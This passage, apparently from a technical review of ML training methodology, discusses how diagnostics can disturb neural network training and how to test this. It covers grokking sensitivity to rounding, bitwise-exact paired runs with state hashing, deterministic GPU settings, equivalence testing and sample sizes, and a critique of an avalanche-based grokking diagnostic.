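The learning rate also complicates the comparison between the two checkpoints, because in the published schedule it was nearly four times higher at step 2,000 than at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final separation had a correlation of 0.64 with the sensitivity score and 0.98 with the learning rate. In a test on all three seeds, adding the score to simple statistics such as the learning rate and gradient norm improved some predictions and worsened others. The disturbance experiments are good evidence that sensitivity varies during training,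 but the score may not be the best way to predict it.

### Why the average loss hides the difference

The loss is an average over many predictions, so it can stay the same even when small changes in probability alter which token the model ranks first. Suppose that at one position the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.31 and a rival 0.30, while at another it gives the correct token 0.30 and a rival 0.31. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so the average is (1.171 + 1.204) / 2, or about 1.19. If a disturbance swaps the two probabilities at both positions, both predictions change, but the average loss is exactly the same and the accuracy is still one out of two.

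If the top score leads the next one by a margin μ, the prediction stays the same as long as no score moves by as much as μ/2. Small changes in the scores therefore mostly affect such close calls, where the model was almost undecided. The smaller model was rarely confident, as its validation loss was still 3.92 at the end of training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token.

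Gains and losses can also cancel out in a benchmark score. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the disturbance changed 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physical situations, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Each question has two possible answers, so 14 answers must have changed from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Random guessing would score 50%, so many of the original answers may have been little better than guesses.

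Generated text has no such averaging. The model uses each token it generates as input for the next, so one early change affects everything after it. This is why almost no generated text stayed identical after the disturbance at step 2,000, even though the copies still agreed on most individual tokens.

If the loss curves with and without a diagnostic match, the diagnostic may still have changed the run.

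### Rounding and grokking

Grokking is a harder test than average loss because a run either reaches high test accuracy or doesn't. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to give the last digit of the sum of two digits. The network had only 11,856 parameters. A run counted as grokking if its accuracy on unseen pairs ever reached 70%. In the runs Ootani plots, test accuracy followed training accuracy fairly closely, with a much shorter delay than in the original grokking experiments.

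Ootani trained the network twice with each of 300 seeds, first using one processor thread and then four. Threads share a calculation, and changing their number can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Both runs for each seed used the same initial parameters, training examples and batch order, so only rounding could differ. Using 16 threads gave the same bits as using four, because the mathematical library added the numbers in the same order.

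| Result | One thread or four, 300 seeds | CPU or GPU, 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked in the first environment | 74 | 86 |
| Runs that grokked in the second environment | 81 | 85 |
| Seeds whose outcome changed | 49 | 19 |
| 95% interval for the difference in rates, first minus second | −6.9 to +2.2 points | −7.8 to +9.8 points |

Some of the changes were large. With seed 57, the best test accuracy fell from 80% with one thread to 0% with four, while with seed 132 it rose from 25% to 100%. Switching from one thread to four stopped 21 seeds from grokking and made 28 others grok. If each of these 49 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time, so there is no good reason here to think that the thread count affects the overall rate of grokking.

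The CPU-to-GPU experiment used a stronger weight decay, which is why more runs grokked. Moving to the GPU also changed the order of addition, and Ootani turned off a lower-precision GPU mode so that both devices used full 32-bit arithmetic. The number of changed outcomes depended on the definition of grokking. With thresholds from 60% to 80%, it ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread experiment and from 8 to 23 in the GPU experiment. Some runs had therefore crossed the threshold only slightly, but Ootani detected no shift in the overall grokking rates at any of the three thresholds tested.

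These results don't rule out a small effect on the average, since the interval for the thread experiment includes rates up to 6.9 percentage points higher with four threads. The results also come from one tiny network on one kind of task, and Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are equally sensitive. Within this setting, though, a diagnostic that changed only the order of addition could determine whether a particular run groks.

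### A different run from the same distribution

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) gives another reason not to treat divergence as evidence of harm. Jordan trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and the runs often disagreed about individual images. For example, 36.2% of runs labeled one image correctly.

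Jordan split the test images into two halves to find out whether the runs with higher accuracy had produced better networks. On the second half, the quarter of runs that had done best on the first half beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 points. Most of the variation in accuracy was therefore luck with a particular set of test images. He estimates that the variance in accuracy on all possible images of the same kind was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set.

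If a diagnostic only replaces one such run with another, the new network should be about as accurate as the old one on new images. However, Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when training was unstable or very short, and when the test images came from a different source than the training images. He also reproduced the effect of a one-bit change, but found that it depended on the length of training.

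A diagnostic that accidentally normalises the training gradient, as in the earlier example, changes the training method itself and may shift the average result across runs. Both this error and a harmless rounding difference can send two runs far apart, so we can't distinguish them by measuring the separation between the runs.

Finding a shift in the average requires many seeds. Ootani varied the weight decay to confirm that the grokking rate responds to a real change. The rate rose from 20% with no weight decay to 90% at the best setting, a difference large enough to see with ten seeds per setting. Smaller differences can appear by chance in small samples. Ootani's early observations suggested that a change in thread count cut the rate from 95% to 55%, but the effect disappeared in the larger paired comparison. Ootani treats any difference below about 30 percentage points in a ten-seed comparison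 as noise, so it could miss a diagnostic that stopped one run in five from grokking.

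## Paired runs with and without the diagnostic

A researcher trains the same network with and without the diagnostic and compares the whole training state after every step to find where the runs first differ. That first difference is much more informative about the cause than how far apart the runs end, because either a serious fault or a single rounded digit can make them end far apart.

### The exact test

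1. Fix the software versions, hardware, number of processors, random seeds and data order, and turn on deterministic settings.
2. Train twice without the diagnostic and confirm that the two runs are bitwise identical.
3. Train again from the same starting state with the diagnostic on.
4. In all of these runs, record a hash (a short fingerprint) of every part of the training state after each step.
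5. Compare the hashes and find the first step and the first tensor that differ.
6. Train once more with a deliberate small disturbance instead of the diagnostic, and confirm that the comparison detects it.

The second step is needed because a program whose results vary between runs can produce a mismatch that the diagnostic didn't cause. One matching pair may not rule this out. If a timing fault changes one run in ten, two runs will both be unaffected 81% of the time. If the fault then appeared in the third run, the researcher would blame the diagnostic. After a mismatch, it is worth repeating both kinds of run to see whether the difference always comes with the diagnostic.

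The comparison should cover the data as well as the network. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend storing the exact sequence of training examples, with a checksum for each pass through the data. They also recommend checksums for the optimizer's memory and the running means in batch normalization.

### Hashing the training state

Storing the full state after every step would take too much space. With AdamW, the state of a network with a billion parameters contains at least three billion numbers, which take up 12 GB in 32-bit precision, or 360 TB over 30,000 steps. SHA-256, a standard hash function, reduces any amount of data to 32 bytes, and two different states are extremely unlikely to have the same hash.

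The program should hash the stored bytes, because comparing numbers can give the wrong answer. Floating-point arithmetic treats 0 and −0 as equal, but they have different bits, and dividing 1 by them gives +∞ and −∞. NaN ("not a number") doesn't count as equal even to itself, so two identical copies compare as unequal. Python's built-in hash function is also unsuitable because, for text, it normally gives different results each time the program starts.

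Hashing large tensors byte by byte is slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a faster method that splits each tensor into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state of their billion-parameter model on CPUs, which took about six seconds at every step. Hashing took up 4.9% of the training time on one eight-GPU machine and 21.4% on six machines, because the rest of the step was faster on six.

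The hashing code is itself a diagnostic, so every run in the comparison has to include it. Even then, it can hide an effect that depends on timing. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that ByteDance uses to find where two training runs first differ. The system computes a small fingerprint of each main operation's inputs and outputs, in the same GPU queue as the operation. When its developers tried a simpler tracer that made the whole GPU wait, they could no longer reproduce four of 20 known bugs. To guard against this, a researcher can add a pair of runs that compute a hash only at the end.

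### Finding the first difference

A single hash of the whole state can detect a change, but hashing each tensor separately also shows which tensors changed. Hashing the gradient before the optimizer uses it further narrows down the source of the change.

| First difference between the runs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| State of a random generator | The diagnostic drew a random number |
| Running means in batch normalization | An extra forward pass in training mode |
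| Gradient, although the parameters, batch and random numbers match | A gradient left in storage, a hook that returned a new gradient, or different arithmetic |
| Parameters or optimizer memory, although the gradient matches | A direct write to the state, or a changed learning rate |

A researcher who can repeat parts of a long run doesn't need to record a hash at every step. *Verde* (2025) describes a method for settling disputes between two parties who claim to have run the same training program. A referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. Both parties then repeat only the segment before it, with checkpoints closer together. With 30 checkpoints per round, three rounds can find one step among 27,000, because the segments shrink from 900 steps to 30 and then to 1.

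Experience at ByteDance suggests that comparing runs exactly is a much better way to find faults than watching the loss. In one run on more than a thousand GPUs, a fault in the backward pass occasionally corrupted a few numbers. The loss matched that of a correct run until step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at the next step. Engineers had spent five days on the problem without finding the cause, and estimated that the search would have taken 15 minutes with OpGuard. When Zhou and colleagues turned off OpGuard's deterministic settings and ignored differences below 0.001, it located only seven of 20 bugs exactly. These faults were in training software, but the search for a fault in a diagnostic is the same.

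### Positive controls

Finding no difference between the paired runs is evidence that the diagnostic leaves training unchanged only if the comparison would have detected a change. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) applies this principle to a probe that measures how a network responds to further training. In one control, the median effect of a known manipulation rose from 0.208 at the weakest dose to 1.447 at the strongest. Another control tested the advance prediction that the probe would separate re-initialised networks from untouched ones at all four checkpoints, and the prediction failed. A control with only one strong disturbance could have made the probe look better than it was.

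Two simple controls for the exact test are drawing one extra random number, which should immediately change the generator's hash, and flipping the last bit of one weight, which should change the hash of one parameter tensor. If either hash still matches, the comparison has left out part of the state. A program with separate generators for the CPU and the GPU needs a control for each, because a draw from one doesn't change the other.

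Another control is to overwrite the diagnostic's copy of the gradient with NaN. Almost any calculation that includes NaN gives NaN, so if the copy shares memory with the training gradient, or the optimizer uses the diagnostic's output, the next update will usually fail visibly. Otherwise, training will continue as before. This adapts a technique that Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Plumbline*, their paper on Amazon's system for checking language-model training. They fill every parameter with NaN before loading a saved model, so any parameter that the program fails to load is easy to spot.

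### What deterministic settings cover

PyTorch's main setting for repeatable runs, torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True), selects a repeatable version of each operation where one exists. If an operation is known to be non-deterministic and has no alternative, the program stops with an error. The user still has to seed every random generator and turn off the timing test that chooses convolution algorithms. Even then, PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results in a different release or on a different type of machine.

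The option warn_only=True makes the main setting much weaker, because PyTorch then prints a warning instead of stopping, and the fast versions of attention keep using their non-deterministic backward pass. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) used this option to allow one of those versions. Its resumed runs matched uninterrupted ones to within one part in a million on every logged quantity, including losses, accuracies and the size of the parameters. This is good evidence that resuming worked, but even a difference that small would fail the exact test. According to PyTorch's current documentation, warn_only=False makes the same backward pass deterministic.

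Deterministic operations are often slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can process up to 37.9% less data per second. Its scheduling method makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster than an existing version, which recovers part of the loss.

### Many processors

Training on many GPUs requires averaging their gradients, which adds another sum whose order matters. The standard NVIDIA library for this may add the gradients in a different order if the number of GPUs or the connections between them change. Donaghy and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that always combines the gradients in the same pairs. On 48 GPUs, their whole system processed about 217,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.1 million for an optimised PyTorch version of the same model. But their system also produces the same bits on different types of processor, which a paired test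 doesn't require, so the test doesn't usually cause this fivefold slowdown.

Other recent work makes large-scale exact tests more practical. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses bitwise-identical training in a 4-bit number format across platforms and ways of dividing the work.

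Determinism depends on the particular combination of model and software, though. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip company's training software, warns that its deterministic settings don't cover some of the specialised GPU code for DeepSeek-V4. In a test on an eight-layer version, two parts of that code gave varying results, but only in the backward pass. AMD obtained repeatable runs by turning off this code and many other optimisations. The version of attention used in those runs needs so much memory that it only works on short texts, and AMD calls the configuration "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". AMD compared the losses printed by two runs, which is a weaker check than hashing the state because printed losses may not show small differences.

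AMD also notes that full determinism generally requires the same number of GPUs and the same division of work. If a diagnostic takes over one of the GPUs, the run without the diagnostic must leave that GPU idle. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of a different layout.

### An exact test of a curvature probe

Published exact tests of diagnostics are rare. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (Ashmitha R and Frochte, 2026) includes one for a probe that estimates the curvature of the loss. The probe moves the parameters a trial distance and computes the loss, halving the distance until the loss falls by enough. It then restores the parameters. A short final distance indicates high curvature.

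The probe can also lower the learning rate if the user has set it too high, which makes it an in-line method. When the learning rate is already low enough, training should continue as if the probe had never run. The probe runs the network several extra times, which could disturb the random number generators and the running means in batch normalization.

Ashmitha R and Frochte tested the probe on nine network architectures, using deterministic operations. They hashed the parameters, the buffers and the states of the CPU and GPU random number generators before and after the probe ran. They also trained each network for one step with and without the probe and compared the results bit by bit. Comparing runs without the probe confirmed that the step was repeatable. All the hashes matched, and the first update was bitwise identical whenever the probe did not change the learning rate.

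An older version of the probe, which had produced the paper's main results, restored only the parameters and failed the same test. It changed the running means in the two architectures with batch normalization and the random number generator state in the two with dropout. This failure served as a realistic positive control because it came from a real mistake. The median effect on test accuracy was only −0.1 percentage points, so comparing accuracies would probably not have revealed the mistake.

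The nine-architecture test covers a single update, but longer runs also provide some evidence. On a text-classification task, ten passes through the data with the corrected probe gave exactly the same results as ordinary training for every seed, while the older version changed the accuracy by a median of 0.3 points. On image tasks, the software was not deterministic enough for this comparison.

Other studies have compared training with and without a diagnostic for other purposes. The overhead tests in *Traceprop*, for example, measure how much gradient logging slows training, but not whether the logging changes the parameters.

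### What a pass leaves open

A passed test covers only the steps that the researcher ran. If a diagnostic takes a reading every 500 steps, a 100-step test might never run it. Taking a reading at every step makes the test stricter but could miss a fault that occurs only when readings are far apart, so it makes sense to test the real schedule too. The test should also include events such as saving a checkpoint and starting a new epoch. In the forum case where an extra evaluation changed the shuffling, the training losses were the same throughout the first epoch.

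Deterministic settings can also hide the effect that the researcher wants to find. They disable one of PyTorch's four versions of attention and change the backward pass of two others. AMD's settings also turn off PyTorch's compiler, so a run that uses them can't reveal whether the diagnostic affects training by changing how the compiler groups operations. Deterministic runs also skip the timing test that chooses a convolution algorithm, so they can't reveal whether the diagnostic changes that choice.

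If runs with and without the diagnostic match exactly in deterministic mode, that is strong evidence against coding mistakes such as an extra random draw, at least on the tested steps. Testing whether the diagnostic affects training in the faster production mode is harder, because runs in that mode may differ even without it.

### Measuring the noise floor

Some programs can't produce identical results on repeated runs, even in a test mode. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a guide to Isaac Lab's software for training robots in simulation, doesn't guarantee deterministic results for scenes with cloth or soft objects. Changing a simulation setting during a run can also alter the order of operations on the GPU, and the resulting differences can grow over thousands of simulated frames.

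For such programs, the researcher first needs to measure how much results vary between runs without the probe. Repeating a run with the same seed measures the variation caused by the hardware and software, while using different seeds also includes variation from the starting parameters and data order. When Ashmitha R and Frochte repeated ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with the same seed, test accuracy changed by a median of 0.8 points and by as much as 1.8. Runs with and without the probe differed by a median of 1.1 points for one version of the probe and 0.6 for the other. With only five seeds, they could not tell the correct version from the faulty one.

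Comparing single steps avoids much of this noise, because small differences have had no time to grow. Wen and colleagues compare the gradient g of each group of layers with a trusted reference:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Two noise floors come from computing s for two identical runs and for a reference calculation in two different precisions. A layer group fails if its s is more than four times the larger noise floor. If the floors are 0.001 and 0.003, for example, the limit is 0.012. When a limit might hide a fault, that fault is deliberately inserted and the check must catch it. An unfinished comparison never counts as a pass.

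Amazon uses these checks to find errors in training software, but the rule would also work for a diagnostic if the reference were the same step run without it. The rule can miss a small, consistent bias. With a limit of 0.012, a diagnostic that always shortened the gradient by 0.5% would pass. The effect could build up over thousands of steps, and longer runs are needed to find out whether it does.

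### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the diagnostic has no effect. With too few runs, the result will usually not be significant, even when the diagnostic does harm.

Suppose final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the diagnostic truly lowers it by 0.3. With five runs in each group, or arm, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

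0.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.32

The difference has to exceed about 0.62 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test would therefore miss the harm about 84% of the time. But with thousands more runs, even a difference of 0.02 points, which is too small to matter, can become significant.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin ε that the researcher chose beforehand. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. One must rule out a difference of −ε or lower, and the other a difference of +ε or higher. With a 5% error rate, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −ε and +ε. Too few runs make the interval wide, so a small experiment tends to fail the test.

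Ootani changed the number of processor threads in a grokking experiment and found no significant change in the grokking rate over 300 pairs of runs. The 90% interval for the change, calculated from the published counts, is −6.2 to +1.5 percentage points. This would establish equivalence with a margin of 7 points, but not with a margin of 5.

### How many runs

If the true difference is zero, the approximate number of runs needed in each arm is

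n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / ε²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, z₁ depends on the error rate and z₂ on the power, which is the probability of passing when the two versions really are equivalent. For a 5% error rate and 90% power, both are 1.645. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a margin of 0.3,

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.09 ≈ 60.1

so the experiment needs about 61 runs per arm, or 122 in total. The formula uses a normal approximation, and the exact number is slightly higher because the researcher also has to estimate σ.

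The requirement of 61 runs per arm for 90% power depends heavily on the assumption that the true difference is zero. If the diagnostic lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, still well within the 0.3-point margin, 61 runs per arm give only about 71% power, and reaching 90% takes about 108. Halving the margin to 0.15 points quadruples the original requirement.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds on small and medium tasks and at least three on tasks that need a lot of compute. In this example, five unpaired runs per arm would give a 90% interval extending about 0.52 points on each side of the observed difference, so the test could not pass even if the two averages were identical.

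Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. The number of pairs required is the formula's result multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of the two runs in a pair. With a correlation of 0.5, about 31 pairs are enough. In Ootani's experiment, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.58, so the seed had a considerable influence on whether a run grokked, even though rounding changed many outcomes. The seed may have less influence in other networks, and pairing would then help little.

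Training logs may also make the comparison more precise. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) analysed 450 runs and found that adjusting for the validation loss early in training narrowed most confidence intervals when there were many runs. But searching a large set of logged quantities for the one most closely related to the result usually made the estimate less precise, so it is better to choose the adjustment in advance.

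### Choosing the outcome and the margin

The outcome should depend on what the researcher will use the run for. Someone who wants an accurate network can compare final accuracy, while someone studying grokking also needs to compare the step at which it occurs. If the outcome is whether a run groks at all, the experiment can require many runs. With a grokking rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 540 runs per arm.

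Loss alone is weak evidence that training is unchanged. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which compares different programs for training the same model on clinical text, calls the loss and gradient norm a "thin comparison vector". It recommends adding the model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs, summaries of the parameter updates, and statistics of the internal signals. Runs with different seeds will disagree on some predictions even if the diagnostic has no effect, so the disagreement between runs with and without it should be compared with the disagreement among runs within each group.

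A claim that the diagnostic leaves several outcomes unchanged gets harder to support with each added outcome, because every test has to succeed. With three independent outcomes and 90% power for each, all three tests succeed only 73% of the time, so the experiment needs more runs.

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, if a researcher compares two training methods that differ by 1 point, an error of 0.3 points would not reverse their order. The margin should not be based on the noise, because a noisier program would then pass the test more easily. Wen and colleagues' limit of four times the noise floor has this problem. It is suitable for deciding when to investigate a difference, but it doesn't show that smaller differences are harmless.

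### When only one large run is affordable

For a large language model, even two complete runs may cost too much, and they would not be enough to estimate the variation between runs. A researcher can still test short stretches of training. *SciCheck* (2026), which describes a way to verify that someone trained a model as claimed, points out that a few steps are repeatable, up to rounding differences, if the starting state and the batches are known.

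Developers could save the full training state at ten points in a 30,000-step run, then train for 20 steps from each point three times, twice without the diagnostic and once with it. This adds 600 steps, or 2% of the original run. The points should include the start of training, where small disturbances often have the largest effect, and at least one 20-step stretch should cross into a new pass through the data. If the production software isn't deterministic, the difference between the two runs without the diagnostic provides a noise floor for each stretch.

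Using a smaller version of the model makes the full exact test practical. To check a new model, Wen and colleagues use only its first few layers, chosen to include every type of layer, with the real weights. This can expose a hook that returns the wrong value or a layer whose buffers change, but not a problem that needs the full model, such as a diagnostic that runs out of memory or changes the timing of communication between hundreds of GPUs.

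The result of an equivalence test on a small model is harder to apply to the large one, because one may respond more strongly to a disturbance than the other. If short stretches of training with and without the diagnostic match exactly, the developers can report that the diagnostic changed nothing during those steps. If they match only to within the noise, any effect on the large model's final accuracy remains unmeasured.

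## One diagnostic inside and outside the update

In April 2026, Ping Wang published two papers on grokking that together test the same diagnostic in-line and in shadow mode. In the paper on XOR, a simple logical task, the diagnostic altered the gradients before the optimizer used them. The paper that added modular addition included a control in which the diagnostic altered only copies of the gradients. The diagnostic's main reading, called D, was similar in both modes, and Wang concluded that the diagnostic is non-invasive. The comparison indicates how stable D is, but it can't show whether the diagnostic disturbs training, because neither mode is a run without the diagnostic.

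### How the avalanche diagnostic works

The diagnostic adapts a 1992 model of earthquakes by Olami, Feder and Christensen. When the force on a block of rock exceeds a threshold, the block slips and passes part of that force to its neighbours, which may then slip too. The chain of slips is called an avalanche.

Wang replaces the blocks with parameters and the forces with gradient entries:

1. Take the 90th percentile of the entries' absolute values as the threshold.
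2. Let every parameter above the threshold give away 30% of its entry, divided equally among its neighbours on a fixed graph.
3. Repeat with the same threshold until no entry exceeds it, for at most 20 rounds.
4. Count the events, where one event is one parameter giving away part of its entry. The total is the size of the avalanche.

Neighbours on this graph need not be connected in the network. Wang and Du (2026) later applied the procedure to language models in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*. They use a random graph that grows one node at a time. Each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, so the earliest nodes tend to become hubs. If a program numbers the parameters in the order it stores them, most hubs will be parameters from the first layers, which could affect the avalanches for reasons unrelated to learning.

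For a small example, take a hub with a gradient of 10 and three neighbours with gradients of 1, and set the threshold at 5. The hub gives away 3, so each neighbour receives 1:

(10, 1, 1, 1) → (7, 2, 2, 2)

The hub is still above the threshold, so it gives away 30% of 7, which is 2.1:

(7, 2, 2, 2) → (4.9, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7)

Now no entry exceeds 5, and the avalanche ends with a size of 2. The entries still add up to 13, but the gradient points in a different direction. The cosine between the original and final gradients is 57.1 / (10.15 × 6.77), or about 0.83, which is an angle of about 34 degrees. The entries are signed, so a neighbour that started at −1 would have reached 0 after the first event.

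Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant doesn't change the avalanche size, because the threshold scales by the same factor. A loss scale left in the gradient therefore affects the avalanche size only through rounding. For the same reason, the avalanche size gives no information about how large the gradient is.

### From avalanches to D

D describes how the largest avalanche, s, grows with the number of parameters, N:

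s ∝ N^D, or log s = D log N + c

To estimate D, one trains networks of several sizes, plots log s against log N and measures the slope of the best-fitting line. A network with ten times as many parameters has an avalanche ten times as large if D is 1, about 16 times as large if D is 1.2, and about 8 times as large if D is 0.9.

Wang calls D the effective dimension of the gradient avalanches and borrows terms from the physics of phase transitions, describing networks with D below 1 as subcritical and those with D above 1 as supercritical. Wang and Du more cautiously describe D as a scaling exponent, not a literal geometric dimension, and state that a value near 1 doesn't by itself establish that a network is at a critical point.

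The percentile threshold helps keep D near 1. About 10% of the entries exceed the 90th percentile whatever the gradient looks like, so the first round produces about 0.1N events. Each parameter can pass on part of its entry at most once per round, so 20 rounds can't produce more than 20N events. D can differ from 1 only if the number of events per parameter changes with the size of the network.

The changes Wang found are modest when expressed as events per parameter. The networks for modular addition had between 6,635 and 115,003 parameters, a 17-fold range. If D is 1.12, the largest network has about 41% more events per parameter than the smallest. If D is 0.92, it has about 20% fewer.

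### What happened to D at grokking

The output of XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Wang trained simple layered networks of eight sizes on this task. XOR has only four possible inputs, so "grokking" here applies in the looser sense of abrupt learning.

For modular addition, Wang used transformers with one layer and four attention heads, in six widths. The networks learned to add modulo 59.

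| Task | D before grokking | D after grokking | Largest difference between shadow and in-line D near grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

D crossed 1 in both tasks, but in opposite directions. Wang repeated the modular-addition experiment with 47 in place of 59 and again found a crossing. At grokking, D was 0.89 ± 0.03 for 59 and 0.91 ± 0.03 for 47. These values are already about three error bars below 1, so D probably crossed 1 somewhat before grokking, rather than precisely at it as Wang describes.

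Random gradients also give a D of about 1, as Wang acknowledges, so the evidence is that D crosses 1 around the time of grokking, not that it is close to 1. Combining avalanches from before and after grokking would hide this crossing. When Wang pooled them for modular addition, the cutoff in avalanche size grew with an exponent of about 1.02, which is the average of 1.12 and 0.92 and close to the value for noise.

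Wang describes D = 1 as a boundary between two phases of learning, and also suggests that it is an attractor, a state towards which training moves from either side. The boundary description fits the numbers better. The XOR results don't fit an attractor well, because D started 0.10 away from 1 and ended 0.20 away. In modular addition, the distance shrank only from 0.12 to 0.08.

The opposite directions add little support for either idea. Wang predicts that D will cross 1 at grokking, falling in tasks where it starts above 1 and rising in tasks where it starts below. Only the crossing at grokking tests this prediction, because any curve that crosses 1 must move in the predicted direction. The two tasks also used different types of network, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the task or the network determines whether D starts above or below 1.

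### Putting the avalanche into the update

In the XOR paper, the optimizer received the gradient left after the avalanche. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the hub in the earlier example would move by 0.49 instead of 1, and each neighbour by 0.27 instead of 0.1. The diagnostic therefore changes the learning rule by shifting part of the step from parameters with large gradients to their neighbours on a random graph.

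In the XOR task, Wang found that this turns the gradient by an average of about 30.6 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.86. A vector turned by that angle has a sideways component about half its length. By comparison, earlier experiments made paired runs diverge with tiny disturbances applied only once.

The shadow control addresses the objection that D may have crossed 1 in the XOR paper only because the diagnostic was altering training. In this control, the optimizer receives the raw gradient. Wang subtracts the in-line D from the shadow D at matching points in training.

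To match the points, Wang measures time relative to grokking:

t = (epoch − g) / g

where g is the epoch at which grokking happened. If a network groks at epoch 200, then t is −0.5 at epoch 100 and 0.5 at epoch 300. The differences of at most 0.14 and 0.11 apply between these two values of t.

### What the comparison can test

The shadow run should be undisturbed because of how the program works, not because its D resembles the in-line D. The program still has to keep its random draws separate from those of training. It uses random draws to build a graph, and for very large gradients Wang and Du also estimate the 90th percentile from a random sample of entries. Wang and Du analysed saved data, so these draws could not affect their networks.

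Both arms of Wang's comparison include the diagnostic, so comparing them might miss a fault they share, such as an extra random draw. The exact test described earlier would detect it, because that test includes runs without the diagnostic.

D is also poorly suited to detecting a disturbance. The in-line run uses gradients rotated by about 30 degrees, so its parameters must soon differ from those of the shadow run. If D is still similar in both runs, it can stay almost the same when training changes a great deal. That is useful in a measurement, but it makes a match in D weak evidence that two runs are the same.

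Aligning the runs to grokking makes the comparison even less sensitive. If the in-line diagnostic delayed grokking from epoch 200 to epoch 400, the two D curves could still match perfectly when plotted against t. Comparing g in the two modes would reveal such a delay.

The comparison can test whether D behaves in roughly the same way with and without feedback. What counts as roughly the same depends on how large a difference in D would matter. If D does behave similarly, the XOR result is less likely to be a product of the altered updates.

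### Is a difference of 0.14 small?

In modular addition, D changed by only 0.20 between the two phases, so a difference of 0.14 is 70% of that change. It is also larger than D's distance from 1, which was 0.12 before grokking and 0.08 after. In XOR, the bound of 0.11 is about a third of the total change of 0.30, but slightly more than D's starting distance of 0.10 from 1.

Two curves can therefore stay within these bounds of each other even if only one of them crosses 1 in the reported direction:

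| Task | D on one curve, before and after | D on another curve that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 59 | 1.12, then 0.92 | 0.98, then 1.06 |
| XOR | 0.90, then 1.20 | 1.01, then 1.09 |

In the modular-addition example, the second curve crosses 1 in the opposite direction. In the XOR example, it still rises but stays above 1 throughout. The bounds alone can't establish that the crossing still occurs when the diagnostic is moved out of the update. That requires the shadow curve itself to cross 1 by more than its uncertainty.

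These examples are deliberately extreme. The bound is the largest difference at any single point near grokking, while the values of D before and after are averages over a phase. Two curves may differ by 0.14 at one noisy point but by much less on average, and then both could easily cross. The largest of many noisy differences also tends to be big even when there is no real difference. It would help to know how much D varies between two sets of shadow runs with different seeds. The stated error of 0.03 for D at grokking gives some idea, but it applies to one moment, not to the maximum over a window.

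The bounds are also observed results, not equivalence margins fixed beforehand. A suitable margin for modular addition would have to be well below 0.08, the smaller of the two distances from 1. A consistent difference of 0.14 would clearly exceed such a margin.

The threshold tends to keep D near 1, but D can still move much further. Wang reports a value of about 1.75 for a group of networks that never grokked. Agreement to within 0.14 is therefore some evidence that the in-line and shadow runs behave alike.

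### Random gradients and the cause of the change

Wang also ran the diagnostic on artificial gradients with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution. D stayed near 1 on every type of graph tested, and Wang and Du report that it varied by less than 0.4% between graph types. The graph alone is therefore unlikely to push D away from 1. This is weaker evidence that the graph doesn't matter for real gradients, because independent random entries have no arrangement for a graph to capture. Wang's report that the crossing in XOR appeared on different graphs is more direct evidence.

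Wang infers from this control that a D different from 1 reflects correlations between gradient entries. But real gradients may also, for example, have more extreme values than the artificial ones, and the proportion of extreme values may depend on the size of the network. That could change D even if the entries were independent.

Shuffling can separate these explanations. Moving the entries of a real gradient to random places on the graph keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, so any effect that remains must come from the values. Wang and Du added this control in their study of two families of language models, Pico-LM and Pythia. They report the clearest results for the number of rounds an avalanche lasts and how that number grows with model size. Shuffling barely changed this growth in Pico-LM, and in Pythia about three-quarters of the departure from random noise remained. Most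 of the effect therefore came from the distribution of values rather than from which parameters had them.

The gap between real and random gradients in D itself was too small in these models to break down reliably. The results also come from language models, not from the small networks that grokked. Still, they show that a departure from the random baseline need not mean that gradient entries have become correlated, and the same shuffle would be a useful test of the original crossings.

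### Networks that did not grok

In a second control, Wang looked at modular-addition runs that did not generalise within the training budget. Their D stayed above 1 throughout. At epoch 100 it was about 1.75, compared with about 1.02 for the runs that later grokked. Wang presents this gap as an early warning because it appeared 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy rose.

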